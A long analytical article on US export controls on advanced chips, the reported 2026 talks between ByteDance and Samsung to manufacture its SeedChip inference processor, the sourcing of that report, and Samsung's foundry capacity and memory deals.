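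The third change matters far more to ByteDance. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, is mainly about overseas data centres, but it also removes the two transistor-count routes for many designers. 이 explains that checks by the foundry or an approved packager no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Those designers are left with only the route for approved and authorised designers. The change was meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up subsidiaries in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to pass the checks.

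The HBM limit did not change, and the November rule's new control on data centres does not cover HBM sold separately. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still revise it.

### Which SeedChip designs Samsung could make

Nobody has published SeedChip's process node, speed, size or memory, so we can only say what the rules would mean for different designs. The date also matters, because the transistor-count routes were still open when Reuters reported the talks in February 2026.

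| Design | Until 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm planar process, TPP under 1,600 | No licence | No licence |
| 16nm or newer, TPP under 1,600, fewer than 30 billion transistors, packaged by Samsung in Korea | No licence | Licence |
| 16nm or newer, TPP under 1,600, 40 billion transistors | Licence | Licence |
| Same speed, size and transistor count as Nvidia's H20 | Licence | Licence |
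| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence |

The H20 in the fourth row is below the 2023 limits, but it uses the H100 die, which has 80 billion transistors. Nvidia is an approved designer and could attest to the chip's performance, so the transistor count did not matter. ByteDance was not an approved designer, so if it had brought Samsung an identical design, Samsung would have had to presume that the chip was restricted.

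The second row was ByteDance's best option. A TPP just under 1,600 means about 199 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a tenth of an H100 and two-thirds of an H20. It would have been difficult to exceed that with so few transistors. Under the density limit, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs at least 270 square millimetres of logic to avoid a licence and more than 500 to avoid a notice to BIS. Spread over 500 square millimetres, 30 billion transistors come to 60 million per square millimetre, well below the H100's 98 million, so ByteDance would have been paying for a modern process and leaving much of the silicon unused.

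Below 1,600 there is no density limit, so the chip could have been small. If we assume a round 140 million transistors per square millimetre, the simpler count reaches 30 billion transistors at 214 square millimetres. A die that size has room for two HBM3E stacks, one on each of two sides, which together deliver 2.5 terabytes a second. At that bandwidth, the 20-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would generate 125 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 167 on an H100.

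Such a chip would do about 80 operations for each byte it reads, again close to what decoding needs in theory. Real chips don't reach their theoretical speed, so arithmetic would probably become a limit sooner in practice. Prefill would be much worse, and ByteDance would need about ten of these chips to match one H100. Still, a company that wanted many modest chips to produce chatbot answers could legally have had a useful one made in February 2026, though it would have been poorly suited to video generation.

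Since 19 November Samsung has needed a licence for that same chip, and BIS normally expects to refuse licences for restricted data-centre chips for Chinese companies. In January the Federal Register (2026) published a more lenient policy, under which Nvidia could get licences for the H200. That policy does not help SeedChip, because it limits shipments to China to half of what American customers receive of the same product, and SeedChip has no American customers. Without a licence, Samsung could make only a chip on an old planar process, which would use much more power for the same work.

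ByteDance's Singapore companies do not change this. A designer in Singapore is now excluded because of its location, and having a parent company in Beijing is a second ground for exclusion.

An American or Taiwanese design partner could change which chips Samsung may make for ByteDance, both before and after November. If Broadcom designed the chip and attested that it was below the performance limits, Samsung would not have to count transistors, and a chip like the H20 would need no licence unless BIS sent Broadcom a letter like the one it sent Nvidia. The permitted TPP would rise from just under 1,600 to just under 2,400. If BIS were notified and did not object, it could in theory approach 4,800 on a die of at least 811 square millimetres. A Taiwanese company that is authorised but not approved would have to apply for approval by the end of 2026 for this option to remain available.

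The exemption applies only if the partner is the chip's designer. WilmerHale describes it as covering exports to an approved or authorised designer, which suggests that the partner would have to be Samsung's customer and then sell the chip to ByteDance. A company that only turned ByteDance's finished circuits into a layout for the factory would have a much weaker claim to the exemption. ByteDance would also be buying a partner's chip made to ByteDance's requirements, so it would lose some of the independence it presumably wanted from having its own chip. A chip above the performance limits would still need a licence, whichever partner designed it.

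The November rule had an effect almost at once. TSMC suspended some Chinese orders it had previously been allowed to fill and generally restricted the affected customers to older processes, according to two sources in AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Samsung also told Chinese customers that it would hold back some chips until it had licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in 박's *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026). The Financial Times named ByteDance and Baidu's Kunlunxin as Samsung customers, according to the same article. How much Samsung held back is unconfirmed, and the report does not identify SeedChip as one of the chips.

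### Do the controls slow China down?

BIS justifies the controls by arguing that China could use advanced AI to plan military operations, improve autonomous weapons and help design weapons of mass destruction, and that these uses require many advanced chips. Running a recommendation feed is not a military use, but a chip that runs Doubao can also run other models, and a foundry cannot know what a customer will do with it.

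There is good evidence that the chip shortage hurts. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Ascend case is further evidence, because Huawei had the most reason of any company to rely on Chinese factories, yet its main AI processor ended up with TSMC's dies. Alibaba's Zhenwu uses an older memory, HBM2e, which may be another sign of the shortage, although its designers could have chosen it before the HBM controls existed.

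Critics usually object that the controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers and so speed up the development they are meant to prevent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Nvidia stands to gain from looser controls, but other evidence supports the objection. Baidu, which had used Samsung and reportedly planned to use TSMC, turned to domestic suppliers for its newest chips after the US stopped TSMC. Such orders give Chinese foundries money and the practice that raises yields.

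It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance had all started chip work before the first of these rules, ByteDance by nineteen months, and the government in Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before that, so the controls did not start the effort. But they probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips that were not yet as good as foreign ones, which helps a new supplier a great deal.

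The objection is also stronger against some controls than others. If only Nvidia's sales are restricted, ByteDance has a reason to design its own chip and can use the best factory that will take the order. Restrictions on Samsung and TSMC remove that option. AsiaOne says the November change closes one of the last ways for Chinese companies to have powerful AI processors made and complicates Beijing's plans to replace American designs. This slows Chinese chip designers in the short run, but over a longer period it could help Chinese foundries if they have the capacity to fill the orders that Samsung and TSMC have to refuse.

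The foundry rule also covers chips that have little to do with AI data centres. Chinese designers of smartphone processors use advanced processes too, and until November many could avoid needing a licence by showing that their chips were for other uses. According to 박, an industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license phone chips but that the delays could seriously disrupt production. Small designers in Singapore and Malaysia with no Chinese owners have lost the same exemption, and the Korean packaging companies that did the checks expect to lose business.

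## What Reuters reported in February 2026, and on whose word

Four unnamed people supplied what Reuters published about SeedChip on 11 February 2026, and none of its claims rests on more than two of them. Mo and colleagues cite no document, but they are careful to say how many people stand behind nearly every statement:

| Claim | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| ByteDance is developing an AI chip and is in talks with Samsung to manufacture it | Two people |
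| ByteDance aims to receive sample chips by the end of March | The same two people |
| The chip is for inference, and ByteDance plans to produce at least 100,000 in 2026 | One of the two, and a third person |
| ByteDance wants to raise production in steps to as many as 350,000 | One source |
| The talks with Samsung include access to memory chips | One source |
| ByteDance plans to spend over 160 billion yuan ($22 billion) on AI-related procurement in 2026, more than half of it on Nvidia chips and the in-house chip | One source |
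| Remarks by a ByteDance executive at a staff meeting in January | A fourth person |
| The code name SeedChip | No source given |

The three single-source claims may all come from one person or each from a different person. Reuters describes the first two sources only as "familiar with the matter", which could mean employees of ByteDance, Samsung or a supplier. Two of the reporters, Potkin and Mo, had written about ByteDance's chip engineers five months earlier, so they presumably already knew people close to the team.

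Only the project and the talks were already under way in February 2026. The samples, the 100,000 chips and the 350,000 were plans, which a source can describe accurately even if ByteDance never carries them out. The 350,000 figure is the vaguest, because it has no date and could be either a total or a yearly rate.

The executive was Zhao Qi, who oversees Doubao and its overseas version, Dola. Zhao told staff that the company's AI investment would benefit every division, admitted that its models lagged behind those of leaders such as OpenAI, and promised continued support for AI development. The source for these remarks had been briefed on the meeting and may not have attended it. The remarks show that ByteDance was willing to spend on AI, but they don't corroborate SeedChip because none of them concerns a chip.

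### The 160 billion yuan budget

The budget figure had been public since December. According to Shah's *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026* (2025), the Financial Times had reported preliminary plans for 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure on AI infrastructure in 2026, which Reuters could not immediately verify. The Financial Times had two people as sources, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). The 2026 total was up from 150 billion yuan in 2025 and included 85 billion for AI processors, according to DIGITIMES's *ByteDance reportedly to increase 2026 capex with major focus on AI chips*.

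Reuters' source in February gave almost the same total and also said more than half would go to chips. This gives the Financial Times some support, though less than it seems, because the source could have repeated the number from the December story. The South China Morning Post had put the 2026 chip budget higher, at nearly 100 billion yuan, with much of it depending on whether Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, according to Digi Bangla Tech's *ByteDance Plans $14.3bn AI Chip Investment in 2026* (2026). ByteDance later raised the overall plan to more than 200 billion yuan, as The Decoder reported in *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*.

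Nobody has said how much of the money was for SeedChip, but it was probably a small part. At $6,000 each, the hypothetical price from the earlier break-even example, 100,000 chips would cost $600 million, or about a twentieth of the $11 billion that makes up half the budget. Most of the rest would go to Nvidia.

### What is missing

Reuters gives no process node, speed, chip size, type of memory or price for SeedChip, and mentions no signed contract. It does not name a design partner or the company that was making the samples.

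The US rules depend on these missing details, so the report does not establish whether Samsung could legally fill the order under discussion without US government permission.

It is also unclear what kind of memory ByteDance wanted. Reuters' source said that memory chips were "in exceptionally short supply" and that access to them made the deal particularly attractive. High-bandwidth memory is the obvious candidate for a chip that has to generate answers quickly, but other kinds were scarce too, and ByteDance may also have wanted memory for its ordinary servers. *Would you like some (semiconductor) wafers with that?* (Farooqui, 2026) reports that commentators in South Korea speculated that ByteDance was interested in Samsung's foundry only as a way to secure memory. Their speculation fits what Reuters' single source said.

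### What ByteDance denied

Reuters quotes a ByteDance spokesperson as saying, "The information about ByteDance's in-house chip project is inaccurate". The spokesperson did not elaborate. Samsung declined to comment, which is little evidence either way because foundries rarely discuss their customers.

ByteDance's statement would be true if even one detail Reuters had been told about the chip was wrong. For example, the samples might have been due in April, the plan might have been for 80,000 chips, or the talks might have been with another foundry or only with Samsung's memory business.

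The statement is hard to read as a denial that ByteDance was designing an AI chip at all. It refers to an in-house chip project as something that exists, although this may be Reuters' wording and not the spokesperson's. ByteDance had also acknowledged its work on AI chips in 2021 and 2022. The statement also doesn't clearly cover the budget or Zhao's remarks, since neither is strictly information about the chip.

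ByteDance did not specifically deny being in talks with Samsung. This supports the report only slightly, because companies often avoid specific denials so that they don't have to comment on the next rumour. ByteDance responded similarly to the report about Broadcom in June 2024, calling it false without publicly explaining which part was false. In February 2026, it also had reasons to play down even an accurate story, as it was negotiating with a supplier, hoping to buy Nvidia's H200 and trying not to attract attention in Washington. In November, the Financial Times gave the Samsung part of the story some support by naming ByteDance as a Samsung customer.

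### When the design must have been finished

On 11 February the end of March was seven weeks away, less time than a foundry normally needs to turn a design into chips. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design, puts the usual time from tape-out to first silicon at 8 to 12 weeks, though customers can save several weeks by paying for priority. Other estimates are longer. Reuters gave three to six months in an article on Meta's training chip, which the Taipei Times (2025) carried, and about six months for OpenAI's first chip, as TechNode (2025) summarised. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for 2nm, the newest node.

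Counting back from 31 March 2026 gives these dates:

| Time from tape-out to samples | Latest date for the finished design |
|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 3 February 2026 |
| 12 weeks | 6 January 2026 |
| 120 days | 1 December 2025 |
| 6 months | End of September 2025 |

If the March target was realistic, ByteDance had almost certainly sent a finished design to a factory before Reuters published its report. That step, called tape-out, typically costs tens of millions of dollars.

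Design work must have begun much earlier. OpenAI and Broadcom, with help from OpenAI's own models, took nine months from initial design to tape-out for their inference chip, Jalapeño, which OpenAI (2026) believes is the fastest such project ever in advanced chips. Even at that speed, ByteDance would have had to start by early May 2025 to finish by 3 February. This is easy to believe, because its dedicated AI chip group was already at work when Potkin and Mo described it in September 2025.

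It is odder that ByteDance was still in talks about manufacturing when some factory must already have had the design. The simplest explanation is that Samsung was already making the samples and the talks were about volume, price and memory. Foundries often make a small first batch for a customer that has not yet placed a large order.

A foundry other than Samsung could have made the samples. According to Ma and Liu, in *ByteDance Steps Up AI Chip Efforts*, ByteDance had planned to make two chips with TSMC, and SeedChip could descend from one of them. But TSMC halted advanced Chinese orders in late 2024, which makes it an unlikely source. Samples from TSMC would have shown whether the basic design worked, but Samsung would still have had to make its own samples from a reworked layout before volume production.

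### Could ByteDance have had 100,000 chips by December?

Once engineers have tested the samples, the factory can start on the production wafers. These take three to four months, according to Wong and colleagues, and final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks, according to the electronics trade association ECIA.

For comparison, Meta's engineers tested a chip called Iris in six weeks and found no major issues, according to an internal memo described by Paul, Cherney and Nellis in *Exclusive-Meta to put AI chip into production in September*. The reporters call this relatively quick. The article appeared on 9 July 2026 and Meta planned to begin manufacturing in September, so the plan left at least seven weeks between the end of testing and the start of production.

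In the table below, ByteDance's testing takes the same six weeks. In the fast case, production starts the day testing ends and every later step takes the shortest time quoted. In the slow case, ByteDance waits as long as Meta did to start production, and every later step takes the longest time quoted.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Samples arrive | 31 March | 31 March |
| Testing ends | 12 May | 12 May |
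| Production wafers start | 12 May | 5 July |
| First wafers finished | 12 August | 5 November |
| First chips packaged and tested | 9 September | 31 December |

In the fast case ByteDance has 16 weeks left to receive its 100,000 chips, and in the slow case it has none. Both cases assume that the first version of the chip is good enough to sell or use, which Wong and colleagues say is rare. A fault that needs new masks could take a month to correct, followed by an eight-week wait for new samples and six weeks of testing. The first production chips would then arrive around 12 January 2027, even at the fastest factory speeds.

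A fault in the wiring layers takes less time to fix because it needs only a few new masks. ByteDance could also have saved time by starting production wafers before testing was complete, accepting that it might have to throw them away. That might have been a reasonable risk for a company with a budget of 160 billion yuan.

Other companies' schedules suggest that the plan was ambitious but not absurd. OpenAI had samples of Jalapeño running in its laboratory in June 2026 and planned a first deployment by the end of the year. That interval is slightly shorter than ByteDance's, but OpenAI had Broadcom's help and did not promise a number of chips by then. Tesla's schedule for AI5, a chip for cars, is much slower. Electrek (2026) reported in July that Samsung might make samples in Texas that year but that Tesla did not expect volume production before mid-2027. Chips for cars have to pass stricter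 tests, and Electrek says they usually take 12 to 18 months to go from tape-out to volume production.

Memory was harder to find than wafers. At the defect rate used earlier, 100,000 chips would take about 3,600 wafers if each chip were as large as Nvidia's H100, and about 440 if each measured 214 square millimetres, the size that would have fitted under the US transistor limit. Large factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month. But if each chip carried two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, ByteDance would have needed 200,000 stacks during a shortage in which Meta had already signed a multi-year supply agreement with Samsung.

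ByteDance would have had to reserve factory space, memory and packaging before production began, which meant by mid-May in the fast case and by early July in the slow one. Wong and colleagues advise telling suppliers about these needs while a chip is still being planned. The talks were therefore late if they were still open in February. ByteDance could meet its target only if it signed within a few months and the first samples of the chip worked.

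### How the story grew

News sites around the world repeated the Reuters report within days, but none of those discussed here adds its own source for the Samsung talks. Several made the plan sound firmer. Techstrong.it described the negotiations as "advanced", and Farooqui wrote that the decision to use Samsung had been made. Bork, in *Bytedance Allegedly Plans to Produce Self-Developed AI Chips at Samsung*, wrote that ByteDance had reportedly ordered at least 100,000 chips and that production would begin in March, whereas Reuters had reported only that samples were due. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung may make AI chips for the firm behind TikTok*, identified Samsung as the maker of those samples and Broadcom as ByteDance's current partner.

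Some accounts also changed the numbers. Techstrong.it and Bork presented 350,000 as an annual rate. Shaik gave the figure as 356,000, and Newsquawk's *ByteDance reportedly plans to produce 100k-300k units of AI chips this year* reduced it to 300,000 and assigned it to 2026. Bork also wrote that around half of the 160 billion yuan would pay for in-house chip development. If all of that half went on the 100,000 chips planned for 2026, each would cost about $110,000, eleven times what ByteDance reportedly paid for an H20.

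Techstrong.it and City AM's *Tiktok parent Bytedance joins race to build in-house AI chips* both specify high-bandwidth memory. This is a reasonable guess, but readers could easily think Reuters' source had said it. The Asia Business Daily's *China's ByteDance Developing In‑House AI Chip, In Talks with Samsung Electronics* is otherwise close to the Reuters report, but attributes the budget to "sources" in the plural.

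City AM weakened ByteDance's denial, reporting that the company called only "some information" inaccurate. The Decoder's *ByteDance turns to Samsung for custom AI chip production* strengthened it by saying the company denied the whole chip project. TechNode kept the denial, Samsung's refusal to comment and the open-ended 350,000 figure intact in two short paragraphs.

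## Samsung as manufacturer and memory supplier, February to December 2026

When Reuters reported the talks in February 2026, Samsung's foundry was losing money and ByteDance, like many companies, could not get enough memory. The foundry lost money in each of the five quarters up to March 2026, according to a Korea Herald article that Beijing Bulletin relayed in June. Choi (2026), in *Samsung Foundry, Home to NVIDIA’s ‘Grok 3’ Chip… Operating at Full Capacity*, dates the losses back to 2022. Samsung doesn't publish separate accounts for the foundry, so both claims rest on outside estimates.

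A foundry pays for its buildings and machines even when they are idle, so making wafers for a new customer on an idle line brings in much more than it adds to its costs. Samsung was also building a $37 billion factory in Taylor, Texas, which was reducing its earnings before producing any chips. It also needed to win the trust of large technology companies, which had long hesitated to give it advanced designs because it competes with some of them in phones and processors. Counterpoint Research put Samsung's share of the foundry market at 7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and TSMC's at 73 per cent.

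The foundry was already recovering. Samsung (2025) announced record orders for the third quarter of 2025, mainly for advanced processes, and the foundry had 121 customers by the end of that year, according to Financial News' *Samsung Foundry Spreads Its Wings Again* (2026). But orders take a long time to reach production, and in February Samsung still had reason to want more orders.

SeedChip would have been a small order for Samsung. The 100,000 chips planned for 2026 would take between 440 and 3,600 wafers, depending on the chip's size. At an assumed price of $15,000 per wafer, Samsung would earn between $7 million and $54 million for making them. Its chip division's non-memory sales were about 6.4 trillion won ($4.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, so even the higher figure is only about 1 per cent of that. Samsung must have been attracted by the further business, including memory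 sales, that could follow from a customer with a 160 billion yuan budget.

### Selling processors and memory together

Only Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron make HBM in large quantities. Shaik suggested in February that Samsung's eagerness for foundry customers gave ByteDance a chance to bargain for memory at the same time. TSMC can't offer both because it doesn't make memory, and SK Hynix and Micron can't because they don't make advanced processors for other companies.

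Mo and colleagues report only that the talks included access to memory, which could mean either of two arrangements. Samsung could reserve a fixed number of HBM stacks for each processor it makes, mount them itself and ship finished parts. US rules favour this arrangement for HBM. Samsung could instead give a foundry customer priority for other memory, such as the kind used in ordinary servers.

A company that has its processors made by TSMC has to buy HBM elsewhere and get it to the packaging line on time. Late memory delays the packaging of finished processors. Samsung can take responsibility for the whole part, but the customer then depends on one supplier for everything.

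In a shortage Samsung can sell all the memory it makes, so promising some to ByteDance costs it nothing as long as ByteDance pays as much as the next buyer would. In return, Samsung's foundry gets work it might not otherwise have had. But once the foundry's lines are full, ByteDance's wafers displace another customer's, and Samsung has no reason to offer memory in exchange for the order.

Samsung made similar offers to American companies during the year. On 18 March it signed a memorandum of understanding with the chip designer AMD that covered HBM4 for AMD's next AI processor and wider cooperation on computing (AMD, 2026). In July it announced a much larger deal with Broadcom for memory and chips made at 2nm and below, worth more than $200 billion over five years, according to Kim (2026) in *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom*. Kim calls the deal a contract, but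 Financial News' *Samsung’s unmatched strength in memory, foundry and packaging keeps winning new orders* (2026) calls it a memorandum of understanding and describes a large order as still to come, so the total may be closer to a target than a firm commitment.

Much of that money is probably for memory. The Broadcom deal averages about 58 trillion won a year, more than twice what Samsung's non-memory chip businesses would earn in a year at their third-quarter rate. Broadcom had reportedly worked with ByteDance on an earlier AI processor, but nobody has linked ByteDance to this agreement.

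### The 4nm and 2nm processes

Samsung's 4nm process was a more likely choice for SeedChip than 2nm, though nobody has reported which process ByteDance wanted. The 4nm process was mature enough for an AI chip due in volume in 2026. The US also limited a ByteDance design to 30 billion transistors at the time, which would have removed much of the benefit of 2nm. The chip would have been smaller and more efficient, but it could not have had more transistors.

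MobileMasr's *Samsung Foundry Surpasses 80% Yield on 4nm Chips* (2026) is a weak source for factory data, but 80 per cent is plausible for a process that had been in development and production for about six years. What that yield would mean for SeedChip depends on the size of the chip behind the figure:

| If Samsung gets 80 per cent on a chip of | Yield at 214 mm² | Yield at 814 mm² (Nvidia's H100) |
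|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 62 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 400 mm² | 89 per cent | 64 per cent |

These figures use the same simple model of random defects as before. If the yield was measured on small phone processors, a very large AI chip would have a poor yield, but a chip small enough to fit under the transistor ceiling would have a reasonably good one in either case.

There is better evidence that the process worked at scale. Samsung uses the 4nm process to make the base die of its HBM4 memory, the logic chip at the bottom of each stack. In October it said this die had reached the highest yield in the foundry's history, even though mass production had only recently begun (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Samsung did not give the percentage. Its memory business therefore also competes with outside customers for 4nm capacity, and more so as HBM4 sales grow. Those sales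 more than tripled between the second and third quarters.

Yields at 2nm were lower, and the estimates conflict. The Korea Herald put them above 60 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and said full mass production usually makes economic sense at about 70 per cent. In August, *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* in Tom's Hardware cited reports of about 55 per cent. The two estimates could refer to different chips, so yields did not necessarily fall. Samsung began mass production of its first-generation 2nm process in 2025 and of the second generation in 2026.

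### Samsung's Chinese customers

Samsung had made an AI processor for a Chinese internet company before. In December 2019, almost three years before the US limits on AI chips, it announced Baidu's first Kunlun chip, a 14nm processor that it would package with HBM. ByteDance reportedly wanted much the same combination.

It is less clear what Samsung still made for Baidu in 2026. MobileMasr lists Baidu, along with IBM and Groq, among the companies that had ordered 4nm chips. The Financial Times' mention of Kunlunxin in November also suggests that Baidu was a Samsung customer. Since Baidu wanted domestic suppliers for its newest chips, the Samsung work may involve an older one, or Baidu may have kept a foreign supplier as a backup.

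Samsung's other known Chinese business is mostly with carmakers. The electric-car maker Nio uses Samsung's 5nm process for self-driving chips, and the much larger BYD was in talks about 4nm and 2nm orders, according to the Korea Herald's industry sources. Choi reported in August that Samsung was counting on Chinese as well as American customers for double-digit growth in foundry revenue in the second half of the year. A Chinese AI order would have fitted that plan.

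The US government had awarded Samsung up to $4.745 billion for the Texas project under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. The award did not prevent Samsung from taking legal Chinese orders, but it was a reason to be careful with them.

### How the foundry filled up

While ByteDance was reportedly negotiating, American companies were taking much of the capacity it would have needed. The best-established order was for Groq, whose inference technology Nvidia now sells. Groq had signed up for Samsung's 4nm process by August 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Starts US 4nm Foundry*. In March 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang confirmed that Samsung was producing the Groq LP30. By late August the Groq 3 LPX, a rack with 256 of these processors, was in full mass production and had the cloud company Nebius as a customer, according to Choi.

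Samsung's work for Groq shows that it could make a specialised inference chip in volume at 4nm. Mass production began three years after the first public agreement, but Groq's plans changed in that time, and ByteDance's design may have been further along when its talks began.

Tesla's order was larger, but production is due later. In July 2025 Samsung announced a contract worth 22.7 trillion won, its biggest foundry order so far, without naming the customer. Elon Musk then said it was for Tesla's AI6 processor, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Lands $17B Foundry Deal* (2025). The contract runs until 2033. Samsung is to make the chip at Taylor, but a delayed engineering run on the 2nm line has reportedly pushed volume production back by about six months, to late 2027.

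Most of the other names come from unnamed sources. In June, TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) cited a Nikkei Asia report that Google was considering Samsung for part of its TPU and that Samsung might make server processors for AMD. Apple and Nvidia had already booked TSMC's most advanced capacity, which gave companies that had never used Samsung a reason to try it.

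In July, *Samsung Foundry comeback builds as Meta, Anthropic weigh chip deals* (Wang, 2026) relayed a Korean report that Meta and the AI company Anthropic were considering Samsung to make processors. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had already invested in Anthropic's latest funding round, and Anthropic said that the three played key roles in supplying memory, storage and logic chips. Because Samsung is the only one of the three with a large foundry, the mention of logic chips added to speculation about an order. Financial News reported later in July that Samsung and Anthropic were negotiating over a 2nm AI chip, but neither has confirmed an order.

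OpenAI went further in September, saying that it was jointly producing and researching next-generation chips with Samsung, according to Hsiao (2026) in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry*. Tom's Hardware is more tentative about production in *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* and expects OpenAI to use TSMC as well.

| Customer | Work at Samsung's foundry | Status in early December 2026 |
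|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Groq inference processors, 4nm | Confirmed, in mass production |
| Tesla | AI6 processor, 2nm | Confirmed contract, not yet in volume production |
| Broadcom | Chips at 2nm and below | Announced, but accounts differ on how binding it is |
| OpenAI | Next-generation chips | Cooperation stated by OpenAI |
| AMD | Server processors, 2nm | Reported (the memory agreement is confirmed) |
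| Anthropic | AI chip, 2nm | Reported talks |
| Meta | Processors | Reported interest |
| Google | Part of a TPU | Reported interest |
| BYD | Car chips | Reported talks |
| Baidu | AI chips, 4nm | Reported order |
| ByteDance | SeedChip | Reported talks |

Samsung's confirmed work was enough to fill its advanced production lines. On its first-quarter earnings call, the company said these lines were already running at maximum capacity. Kwon reported that in July Samsung said the same of all its processes at 8nm and below, and expected its foundry to become profitable in the near future. By late August the 4nm lines were effectively full, and Samsung had reportedly raised prices for some new orders at 4nm, 5nm and 8nm by up to 10 to 15 per cent, after years of cutting prices to attract customers.

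Samsung expects capacity to be even tighter in 2027. Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동* that, on its October earnings call, Samsung forecast that demand at 8nm and below would far exceed capacity and that utilisation would pass 100 per cent, meaning the lines would run beyond their nominal capacity. Samsung plans to expand its 8nm, 4nm and 2nm capacity and to open the Taylor factory. It is equipping Taylor for 2nm, so the factory will not directly help a 4nm customer. Trial production there was due by the end of 2026, with an eventual target of about 50,000 wafers a month.

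Brokers estimated that Samsung's foundry and System LSI, which designs the company's own processors, both made a loss again in the third quarter of 2026, although Samsung said the foundry's results had improved. The chip division as a whole earned an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won, or 72 per cent of its revenue, according to *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan K, 2026). Memory brought in 140.7 trillion of the division's 147.1 trillion won in revenue.

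ByteDance's bargaining position therefore probably weakened quickly. In February it could offer a loss-making foundry new AI business. By Samsung's first-quarter call, the advanced lines were full, and by August a latecomer had to pay more and wait behind Nvidia. ByteDance could still have had its 100,000 chips if it had reserved 4nm capacity by early spring; otherwise it would have had to find a place on full lines. Chen reported in June that Qualcomm was helping ByteDance secure foundry capacity for its next central processor, which suggests that ByteDance struggled to get enough on its own.

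### The request for ten-year memory contracts

In late October, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly asking Samsung for ten-year contracts to supply memory for their AI servers (Shaik, 2026, *Chinese tech giants seek 10-year memory chip contracts with Samsung*). Nobody has reported that Samsung agreed.

Such a long contract would be unusual even in this market, as the Broadcom deal runs for only five years. But the request makes sense given that Samsung said on its earnings call two days later that it had signed long-term memory agreements with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. It wants such agreements to cover 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity in 2030, so companies without one would have to compete for the rest. Samsung also expects the shortage to last into 2028, because new factories take years to build and newer kinds of HBM use larger chips.

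Samsung did not name any of the twenty companies. The Chinese groups could be among the ten still negotiating, but Samsung might hesitate to commit memory to them for a decade. US rules could change several times in that period, and a fixed price could cost Samsung a great deal if memory became even more expensive.

The contracts are probably at least partly for ordinary server memory, which is far too slow to fall under the US limit on HBM. Samsung had sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027, and customers were asking for more. A SeedChip with HBM would therefore need stacks that ByteDance had already reserved or that another customer gave up.

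If ByteDance was still asking for memory in October, the February talks had probably not given it all it wanted. They could still have produced a deal for SeedChip, because memory for 100,000 AI chips would cover only a small part of ByteDance's needs and the company could have needed a much larger deal for its servers.

### No news of SeedChip at Samsung

By 5 December 2026 there seems to have been no public report in English, Korean or Chinese that SeedChip samples had arrived, ByteDance had signed a contract or Samsung had started production. The Korean press, which follows Samsung's foundry closely, repeated the Reuters report in February without adding its own sources.

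The silence is only weak evidence that there were no samples. A first batch is small, few people need to know about it, and ByteDance had already disputed the story. Samsung did not name even Tesla when it announced its largest foundry contract, and the public learned that Tesla was the customer only because Musk said so. An order worth tens of millions of dollars would be too small to need an announcement.

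The lack of reports is stronger evidence against the plan for 100,000 chips in 2026. Packaging companies, server makers and ByteDance's own software engineers would all have known about production on that scale. Reporters with industry sources learned about ByteDance's next central processor, Qualcomm's part in it and the company's plans to buy substrates, so they would have had a fair chance of hearing about SeedChip too. Still, ByteDance can keep quiet for some time about hardware used only in its own data centres, as it did with its first central processor.

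In October Samsung said it planned to start mass production in the fourth quarter of a 4nm neural processing unit (an AI chip) for a large customer it did not name. This leaves some room for doubt, because the timing roughly fits the slower of the two SeedChip schedules worked out earlier, in which the first finished chips arrive at the end of December. But nothing else connects this chip to SeedChip. Samsung also makes 4nm AI chips for the Korean company Rebellions, and it expects large American customers to account for part of its 4nm growth in 2027.

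Even finished chips could now be waiting in Korea for a US licence.

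## Nvidia's sales to China while ByteDance sought its own chip, December 2025 to November 2026

ByteDance expected to spend much more on Nvidia's chips in 2026 than on SeedChip, but it could buy only as many as the US and Chinese governments allowed. The US began to permit sales of a stronger chip, the H200, but China then kept most H200s out.

The H200 has the same processor as Nvidia's H100 but more and faster memory. Its TPP, the US measure of computing power, is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. Its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second, only 20 per cent more than the H20's. The H200 is therefore far better for training, reading long prompts and generating video, but only slightly better for producing a chatbot's answer token by token.

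### Washington's terms for the H200

In December 2025, some weeks after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months for looser controls, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

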